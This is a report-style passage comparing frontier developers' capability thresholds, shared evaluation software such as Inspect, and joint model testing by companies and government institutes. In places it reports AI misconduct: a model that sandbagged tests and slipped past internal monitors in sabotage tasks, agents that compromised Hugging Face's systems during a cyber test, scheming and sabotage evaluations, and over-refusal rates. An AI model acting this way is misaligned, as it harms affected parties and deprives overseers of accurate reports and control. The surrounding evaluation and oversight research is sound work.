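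Standards bodies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notes that several bodies, including ITU itself, the International Organization for Standardization and the OECD, have rich vocabularies for risk and evidence. These overlap only in part, and translating between them is slow and leads to errors. It proposes mapping the existing terms onto one another in a single open glossary, which the standards bodies would then be asked to check. The glossary is still only a proposal, but it would be easier than persuading each body to give up its own terms, and readers could still look up what an older test result meant.

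*Principles and Guidelines* includes a glossary for trials with human participants and 33 guidelines on how to run them. It is a workshop paper, and no company or government has to follow it. The Frontier Model Forum has continued to work on terms in other areas. In a May 2026 brief, it distinguished between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often treat as the same thing.

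The Forum's taxonomies have been used to some extent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that refers readers to the Forum's taxonomy for an explanation of uplift studies. The policy's wording matches Amazon's cyber threshold, and Amazon belongs to the Forum, so this is modest evidence. In testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the other five members as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers outside this group, such as xAI and the Chinese companies, had no part as members in developing the Forum's vocabulary. As of September 2026, the Forum's list of publications still labels both of its December 2024 taxonomies "preliminary" and shows no revised edition of either.

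### Questions that names leave open

Amazon's policy also shows the limits of a shared definition. It explains how a controlled trial measures uplift, but its threshold is "material uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes the company for not specifying how much uplift is material. Other developers write "significant" or "meaningful". The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgment, and suggests the industry agree on what "significant" means. Two companies could therefore run the same trial, find the same 6 points of uplift, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is dangerous.

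Placing a risk in a category also doesn't show how severe it is. The Forum found no standard numerical definition of catastrophic harm among developers, though their frameworks focus on severe harm to many people or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars. The UK's National Risk Register defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. An attack that killed 500 people would fall below the British threshold for deaths, but a developer might well count it as severe harm to many people.

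Scale raises a similar problem. A model might help one group carry out an enormous cyberattack, or help thousands of novices carry out small ones that together overwhelm defenders. Both count as uplift to attackers, but the Forum considers the definition of cumulative uplift an open question.

The choice of risks is partly political. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters of the EU Code "seesawed" over which risks to list, and early drafts included the infringement of fundamental rights. The final Code lists fundamental rights among the wider risks that providers must consider, but not among the four that they must always assess. Test results could not have settled that choice. The Forum likewise says that developers can explain where they set their limits, but that how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI is a matter for public debate.

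## How developers' capability thresholds compare

Each developer decides for itself how much risk to accept and sets the capability thresholds in its safety framework accordingly. The frameworks are similar in outline. In the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, out of twenty that had promised to. It sorted their contents under nine headings, including capability thresholds, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and conditions for halting development. This sorting can show that two companies both have a threshold for biological weapons, but a reader has to compare the wording to learn whether the same model would cross both.

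### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI wrote its current thresholds in April 2025 and still used them to rate GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic's are newer and appear in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 is its threshold for new kinds.

| Threshold | What the model can do, and for whom | Baseline | What follows |
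|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: OpenAI, High | Help a novice with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Biology: OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one without people | None stated | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
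| Biology: Anthropic, CB-1 | Help people with, say, a science degree make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploy it | None stated | The company's existing "ASL-3" protections |
| Biology: Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over more uses, and advice to policymakers |
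| Cyber: OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Existing bottlenecks | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misconduct in large-scale internal use |
| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | Attack hardened systems by new means, with little or no human help | None stated | As for biology |
| Cyber: Anthropic | No threshold | | |
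| AI research: OpenAI, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Strong security |
| AI research: OpenAI, Critical | Outdo human research scientists, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | As for biology |
| AI research: Anthropic | Replace all the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Progress without much help from AI | Stronger security and monitoring, and published risk reports |

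The companies also differ in the evidence they ask for. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group can then call for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by experts, before it judges the evidence as a whole. Anthropic used to name its tests beforehand but stopped in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often. It now argues from whatever evidence it has. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of revisions that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

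Two developers with identical thresholds and results could still rate a model differently if they treat unclear evidence differently. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet European and Californian law, the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not show otherwise. Another company might wait for proof that the model had crossed it.

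That second document also shows why definitions of harm are a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The document for regulators sets the figures at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. Although these figures are at least twenty times lower, the document's upper two tiers for cyber and biology repeat much of the wording of High and Critical, so the capability at which OpenAI acts hardly differs.

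Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have built their thresholds on other principles. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reached the CBRN threshold if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to raise the expected harm from CBRN weapons at a severe scale. Whether a model meets that test depends partly on how many such people there are and what they want. The framework had one threshold for cyberattacks and separate thresholds for speeding up AI research and automating it.

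Meta's February 2025 framework based its thresholds on catastrophic scenarios involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, but not automated AI research. A model was "critical" if it would uniquely enable one of these scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk, in which case Meta would stop developing it. A model was "high" if it gave significant help without enabling a whole scenario, in which case Meta would hold back its release. xAI's August 2025 framework included a different kind of limit, which required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This tests the finished product with its safeguards on, so a very capable model could pass.

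### One biology finding under several frameworks

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The nearest equivalent of CB-1 is OpenAI's High. Both concern people with basic technical training, so a model that meets CB-1 would almost certainly meet High. A model that meets High is less certain to meet CB-1, which requires that those people be able to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, and that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. High requires only that they be able to create a known threat. If a model could guide a student through growing a pathogen but not through spreading it, OpenAI could rate it High while Anthropic placed it below CB-1.

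The safeguards would be similar too. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. OpenAI likewise requires protection against misuse and theft. But the companies judge the strength of these measures differently. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, whereas OpenAI's advisers decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An outsider who knew that Opus 5.5 had met Anthropic's standard could not infer that it would meet OpenAI's.

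Anthropic's negative finding is harder to use elsewhere. CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if it lets this team design and deploy a new weapon, potentially as deadly as COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred specialists in the world it would otherwise need. OpenAI's Critical level is wider in at least one respect, because it includes a model that could make a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish, using laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI's definition also doesn't require the expert to belong to a team that lacks a specialist. Opus 5.5 could therefore fall short of CB-2 and still be Critical in OpenAI's sense.

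This would matter a lot because the two companies respond very differently to their upper biology thresholds. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would extend its protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry as a whole, roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, but it does not promise to reach that level unilaterally.

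The CB-1 finding would probably also have consequences under the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, but each company would need to make its own further assessment. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much Opus 5.5's help raised expected harm. Meta would have to decide whether the model uniquely enabled one of the company's scenarios or only gave significant help towards it, and its response would depend on that decision. The finding would not show whether the model exceeded xAI's limit, because that limit concerned how often the model answered with its safeguards in place.

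### Where Astra's "Critical" rating would fall

Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so the exploits that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical would not by themselves trigger anything in Anthropic's policy. That policy deals only with the catastrophic risks Anthropic considers most important, and the company could still protect such a model or delay it for other reasons.

The closest threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns sabotage by misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. It applies when people rely heavily on a model, give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly suffer sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. OpenAI reported other relevant findings when it released Astra. When testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection, and in some sabotage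 tasks it got past the company's internal monitors. Anthropic would also need to know where Astra was in use, because the model might not cross this threshold in a sealed test environment, even though a model less skilled at hacking might cross it if it helped to train its own successor.

Astra would probably have reached the cyber level in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework. Some models that OpenAI rates only High might have reached it too, and because the framework has a single cyber level, it would not have distinguished them from Astra. Meta's scenarios included the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Astra's browser and operating system exploits are strong evidence that it has the skills needed for this, but they do not demonstrate a complete takeover.

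xAI's limit of one in 20 produces an odd result. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak set, which is above 5%, though it might well stay under the limit on ordinary harmful requests. Whether the model "passes" would depend on which set xAI used.

Even within OpenAI, the rating did not lead directly to a fixed response. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet decided how to handle Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It first warned about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and eleven days later it still had not made the update.

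The halt was partial, with some work on Astra continuing under new security rules while much of it waited. OpenAI had already begun to restrict training after an incident in July, when its agents compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on the largest planned run. From 7 August, OpenAI also monitored every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that its monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI was therefore writing much of its standard for Critical models while applying it, so another developer that wanted to match its response would have found little to copy in the framework itself.

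### Two measures of runaway research

Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that AI could speed up its own development, and both define part of their threshold by the pace of progress. Anthropic sets the line at twice the normal rate, which it explains as two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at twice the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. OpenAI sets the line at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. If the 2024 rate were also a factor of 9 a year, a full year at five times that rate would multiply effective computing power by 9^5, or about 59,000.

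OpenAI sets its threshold at a much higher multiple than Anthropic does, but the two companies use different baselines. OpenAI always compares progress with the 2024 rate. Anthropic compares it with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. If both rates were 1.5 times the 2024 rate, Anthropic's threshold would be three times the 2024 rate. Progress at four times the 2024 rate would then cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, provided that automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

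The other half of each definition can reverse the order. OpenAI counts a superhuman research agent as Critical whatever it costs. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). An agent that outperformed all human scientists but cost twenty times as much as they do could be Critical at OpenAI but below this part of Anthropic's threshold.

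The companies also treat gradual change differently. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not cover a case in which AI tools greatly accelerated research but other obstacles grew, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same. OpenAI's lower threshold could cover this case because it concerns the help that researchers receive. Anthropic has no lower threshold for AI research in version 3.4, but it suggests that one might be sensible.

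### How revisions changed the picture

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer on which weapons to track. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats out of its main categories in April 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its 2026 thresholds name only the first two. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its framework and made AI self-improvement a main category, alongside biology and cyber.

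They have also moved towards using arguments to decide whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic no longer lists the exact safeguards that future models will need and instead asks for a strong case that the risks are under control. OpenAI has added "safety cases", which are structured arguments for a model's safety, and a review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company can explain unusual evidence better in an argument than in a score, but arguments are harder to compare than scores.

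Developers' policies have diverged on what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, from the first version, this meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI has kept its instruction to halt at Critical, although the Astra case shows how much discretion the company has in applying it.

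Frequent revisions make even one company's results hard to compare over time. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite. It changed its definition of CB-2 in May and of automated research in April and July. If Anthropic reports that one model was below a threshold in March and another was below it in August, readers need to check whether the threshold's definition changed in between.

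### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic's change of course depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. An absolute assessment covers all the danger a company's model creates, whatever its rivals do. A marginal assessment leaves out danger that would exist anyway because of other models. If a model would enable 100 people to build a weapon, but a rival's unprotected model already enables 90 of them, the absolute figure is 100 and the marginal figure is 10. If the rival then added effective safeguards, the marginal figure would rise to 100, although the first company's model had not changed.

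The baseline for measuring uplift also affects whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI measures uplift for novices against the tools of 2021, so any help that chatbots have given since then counts towards High. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is the best AI models of 2023, so help that those models could already give does not count. If a company uses today's tools as the baseline instead, a model could fall below a threshold that it would have crossed a year earlier.

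A good argument for marginal reasoning is that withholding a model does little for safety if attackers can use an equally dangerous one. But every developer can make this argument at the same time, and if they all do, none has a reason to improve its safeguards and the total danger stays high. Anthropic tries to limit this problem through disclosure. When it relies on marginal risk, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how this affected its decision, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

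OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its minimum safeguards still depend on those of the developer that is least careful.

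Anthropic's commitments mostly work in the other direction, and the strictest apply only to models that cross its AI research threshold. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong safety case or loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. This second commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make such a case. Anthropic also promises to try to adopt any rival's safeguard that is significantly better and no more expensive, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

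All these clauses require a developer to know how dangerous its rivals' models are and how well their safeguards work. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the facts before it relaxes anything, and Anthropic needs "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor. Yet the companies define their thresholds differently and see little of each other's testing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments apply and will have to use its best judgment.

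## Shared testing software and tests across company lines

A developer can check for itself how dangerous a rival's model is by running a published test on the rival's public model. The two companies can also agree to test each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. In both cases, the result depends partly on the software that runs the test, and testers in several organizations now share much of that software.

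### How Inspect runs a test

UK AISI released Inspect, its testing framework, in May 2024. According to the documentation, testers building a test start with a dataset, usually a table with a prompt in one column and the correct answer, or guidance for marking, in the other. In one simple example, the prompt tells a story about people moving a sweater around a house and asks where one of them will look for it, and the correct answer is "pantry".

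A solver then turns the prompt into a final answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply. Others make the model reason step by step, criticize its own draft, or work as an agent that takes a series of actions. An agent also needs tools, such as a command line, and a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment where the code it writes can't damage the testers' systems. Finally, a scorer marks the answer, either by comparing text or by asking another model, and Inspect saves a log of the run. Testers can repeat the test on another company's model by changing the model's name in the command that starts the test.

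### What has to travel with a test

Suppose one laboratory wants another to reproduce a capture-the-flag result. UK AISI gives a short example of such a test in Inspect, with these settings:

| Setting | Value in the example | What another value could change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explore the system, find a flag in a stated format and submit it | Whether the model knows what counts as success |
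| Tools | A command line and Python | Which attacks the model can try |
| Attempts | 3 | Whether one wrong answer ends the run |
| Message limit | 30 | How long an attack the model can finish |
| Sandbox | Docker, a program that creates isolated environments | Which files and programs the model finds |
| Scorer | Checks whether the answer includes the flag | Which answers count |

The model's commands and the tool's replies both count toward the message limit, so a model that issues one command at a time can issue fewer than 15. In another version of the example, UK AISI also allows three attempts, but it replaces Python with a to-do list and sets no message limit. If two laboratories each reported that a model "solved 40% of capture-the-flag tasks in Inspect", they could have used different versions.

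The second laboratory also needs several things that are not in the table, including the task data, the contents of the sandbox, the exact version of the model, its reasoning settings and the version of Inspect. It should also ask for the logs, so that it can see where a run went wrong and rescore the saved answers under its own rules without paying for new runs. For instance, a laboratory with METR's logs for GPT-5.6 Sol could recalculate the time horizon under whichever rule on cheating it preferred.

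Common software can standardize how testers format, record and rerun a test. They still have to decide whether a 30-message limit is sensible, how well finding flags predicts success in attacks on real companies, and how high a score should cause concern.

### Who uses the shared tools

The best evidence that Inspect is useful comes from organizations that gave up something to adopt it. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, according to UK AISI. Apollo said Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build, and it now writes all its new tests in Inspect. METR has built its own platform on top of Inspect, and a METR staff member called the framework "absolutely central" to its evaluations. UK AISI chose these statements to promote its own product, but both organizations have made choices that would be hard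 to reverse. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code.

Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, began in 2024 as a joint project of UK AISI, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. It grew from about 90 tests in September 2025 to more than 200 by June 2026. Arcadia Impact's autumn 2025 funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, includes statements from users at UK AISI. One, on the chemical and biological team, used the collection to check hunches about new models quickly. Another reported that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of cyberattack tasks, on the public code. Testers also run familiar benchmarks before a testing exercise to check that they have connected a new model properly.

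The large developers have contributed some of their own tests. Inspect Evals includes a set of capability tests from Google DeepMind, and Anthropic has worked to release several of its test environments. There is less evidence that these companies rely on shared software for the assessments behind their release decisions. In November 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that companies still did much of their testing internally and had set up their own evaluation frameworks.

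Singapore's Moonshot packages tests in a similar way. It combines a dataset with a scoring method in a "recipe", and testers can group recipes into a "cookbook". It also has an interface for red-teaming by hand in the same program that runs the benchmarks.

Even a laboratory with a good framework needs somewhere safe to run it. UK AISI published its *Engineering Playbook* in June 2026 to help with this. The Playbook describes five layers of a testing system:

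- Evaluate: the framework for writing and running tests
- Isolate: containment that matches the risk of the work
- Connect: a channel to the model providers that records requests and controls costs
- Run: the computers, data and other resources a researcher works with
- Scale: enough computing power to host the largest downloadable models

UK AISI also publishes the code where it can, so a new institute can copy the whole system or a single layer. This matters for comparing scores because a test that crashes halfway, or a connection that cuts off a model's answers, can lower a score even when the model is capable.

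### When everyone has the same bug

Agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence that a score is correct when they share software, because a mistake in the shared code will give them all the same wrong score. If ten laboratories each write their own code for a test and one makes a mistake, its score will differ from the others, and somebody will probably ask why.

UK AISI's list of corrections to Inspect includes faults that could have had this effect. One fault cut off long answers from Google's Gemini models at a limit on response length. Another could wrongly end a whole task when a limit was reached inside a tool. The first fault's effect on a score would depend on how many answers reached the limit. But because it affected only Google's models, any laboratory that used Inspect to compare Gemini with its rivals could have made the same error in the same direction.

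The individual tests have had faults too. In September 2025, six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI gave Arcadia Impact detailed feedback on Inspect Evals. Users complained that some tests crashed and that others failed silently, because a tool was badly configured or nobody noticed the model cheating. Some users did not trust the tests and ran their own checks first, which duplicated work that sharing was meant to save. Arcadia Impact was asking for money to fix these problems, so it had a reason to emphasize them. Still, the complaints show that government testers had trouble with code they used in serious work, including pre-release testing.

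Tests can also break when software outside the testers' control changes. When Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, released a major update to one of its libraries, some tests stopped working. Arcadia Impact warned that an update could also change how a test behaves without anyone noticing. At the time, it expected to have about two-thirds of the minimum engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and review new code promptly, work that several governments' testers depended on. It asked for $50,000 to get through three months, a tiny sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and donors provided it.

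In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive describe what they learned from the first eight months of running the collection. They developed quality checks to make results reproducible, and statistical methods for deciding how often to repeat a test and how to compare models. All three worked on the project, so their paper is a useful guide to maintenance, but it can't replace a trial in which outside laboratories run the same tests and compare their scores.

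Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) names a London non-profit as the collection's new maintainer and sets stricter rules for contributions. Only people the maintainers have approved can now change the code. Others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them. Authors of new tests can list them in a public register that links to code they keep elsewhere.

Some sources of variation remain. Version 0.30.0 of the test collection, released on 23 November 2026, specifies only a minimum version for most of the software it needs, including Inspect. Two teams that install it as a package on different days can therefore get different versions of Inspect. One of the tests also does not run on the two newest versions of Python that the maintainers list. To reproduce a result, a laboratory needs more than the name of the test collection. It needs a record of the version of each piece of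 software the first team used.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach a model. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models, but the refusals it had trained into them remained.

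OpenAI called this early trial the first of its kind. It mostly examined propensities, or what a model tends to do, such as flattering users, lying or helping with crimes, and was not a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. But the companies ran into problems that would also arise if they tested whether each other's models could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found no model from either company that was "egregiously misaligned". To test cooperation with misuse, they had one Claude model play the user and another grade about 1,250 conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests. The reasoning model o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4, but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations,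 compared with less than 1% for Sonnet.

These comparisons depended heavily on the scenarios. Anthropic's testing agent started from 250 prompts. Bowman and colleagues called this set "fairly arbitrary" and warned that the absolute scores were not meaningful. Large differences between models were more informative because all the models were tested the same way.

The harness, which Anthropic had built for Claude, caused a different problem. In many tests, it made models write tool commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. The harness also discarded hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most.

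SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage much more often than OpenAI's models, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how capable each model was in Anthropic's imperfect harness. The harness could have made OpenAI's models look safer than they were, and a regulator who saw only the success rates might have concluded that Claude was far more dangerous.

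OpenAI (2025) had trouble grading models' answers. It asked 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways, and the Claude models appeared slightly easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, researchers concluded that most of this gap came from errors by the automatic grader, which often marked a model down for steering a user towards something harmless instead of refusing outright.

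OpenAI also tested whether models would scheme, for example by breaking a promise to a supervisor or claiming to have finished an impossible task. It ran each model 100 times on each of 13 scenarios and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. But it had developed nearly all the scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so the Claude models might have done worse on scenarios designed around their own weaknesses.

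Even accurate scores could be interpreted in different ways. Without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. They made fewer errors than o3 but also gave fewer correct answers, and on one of the tests the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same. As an invented example, suppose Claude answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while o3 answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Claude makes 15 errors to o3's 50, but o3 gives more than three times as many correct answers, so which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is.

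Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons, because each had better access to its own models and more experience with them. Anthropic also left out tests that require reading a model's private reasoning, as well as o3-pro, which its software could not easily access. A shared framework that properly supported both companies' models could have prevented many of the tool errors and perhaps let Anthropic include o3-pro, but the companies would still have had to choose which 250 prompts to use.

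The companies drew different lessons. OpenAI wanted more standardized testing software and saw a role for bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its work because they take so much organizing, and thought publishing test materials would reach more people. Relations between the two were also poor. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that August over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

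### The talks of 2026

The closest thing to a repeat was a proposed contract between OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to an agreement. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, the deal would be legally binding, give each company API access to the other's commercial models, and prohibit each from retaining the other's data from the tests.

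News outlets disagreed about what happened next. Mint said the talks were continuing, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, cautioned that the terms could still change. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote on an investment site that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contracts stage. None of these articles reported a signed agreement.

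OpenAI did sign agreements that November, but with outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, these groups can see source code, training data and saved versions of models, and Apollo can examine some models before release. Under the terms reported in September, Anthropic would have tested only models already on sale.

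## Joint testing by the international network of government institutes

Governments have run more joint tests than companies have. Between October 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network held three exercises in which several institutes tested the same models. They wanted to know whether institutes in different countries would get the same result from the same model, not whether the models were safe. In the first exercise, the institutes got different results.

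### What the Network can and cannot do

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UK is the coordinator for 2026.

The Network is a forum for research and has no regulatory powers. Its guidance sets out what evaluators "should" do, but does not oblige members to run tests or accept each other's results, or developers to hand over models. Members also choose which exercises to join. The US did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, although the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Most of the models in the exercises had open weights, which anyone can download, so the institutes did not depend on developers for access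 to them.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on two public benchmarks that leading models had almost mastered. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model included). The results come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

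| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The gap on GSM8K came from unintended differences in how the institutes ran the test. All three showed the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the US used the same eight, but the first scores from those two were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. A model that reaches the limit partway through a problem never gives its answer, and software that looks for the answer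 in the wrong place can mark a correct one as wrong. After Singapore corrected its result, it was within 0.2 points of the American one.

An official who saw only the original scores could reasonably have concluded that Singapore had tested a weaker version of the model. The correction required access to code and logs, and some difference remained even afterward. If the published margins are standard errors, the 1.6-point gap between the British and American scores is about two standard errors, so chance may not fully explain it.

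On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much prompting affected the scores. The US team spent extra time improving its prompts and got a score 9.4 points higher than the UK's. It changed both the instructions and the reasoning, so the scores do not show how much each contributed. All three results are valid, because each measures how well the model does with a different amount of help. The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across several prompting strategies. They also discussed preregistration, in which testers write down their methods before they see any results.

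The US institute alone ran a third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had written all their examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages. They needed native speakers to improve the test.

### Ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, which brought in those speakers, and members presented the first findings in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on them in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili,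 and used a third model to judge the answers. Reviewers at the other institutes then checked its judgments in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing setup affected the results.

Human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results in every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones.

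The judge model disagreed with the human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. The Japanese institute published a breakdown of 400 answers from each of two models. The judge missed 40 of the 81 answers that reviewers found unacceptable from one model, and 19 of 30 from the other. It still agreed with the reviewers on whether an answer was acceptable at least 90% of the time, so even a modest rate of disagreement can hide a serious weakness. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

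The true disagreement may have been larger, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. The Japanese team recommended hiding the verdicts, and Singapore kept them on a separate sheet in the next exercise.

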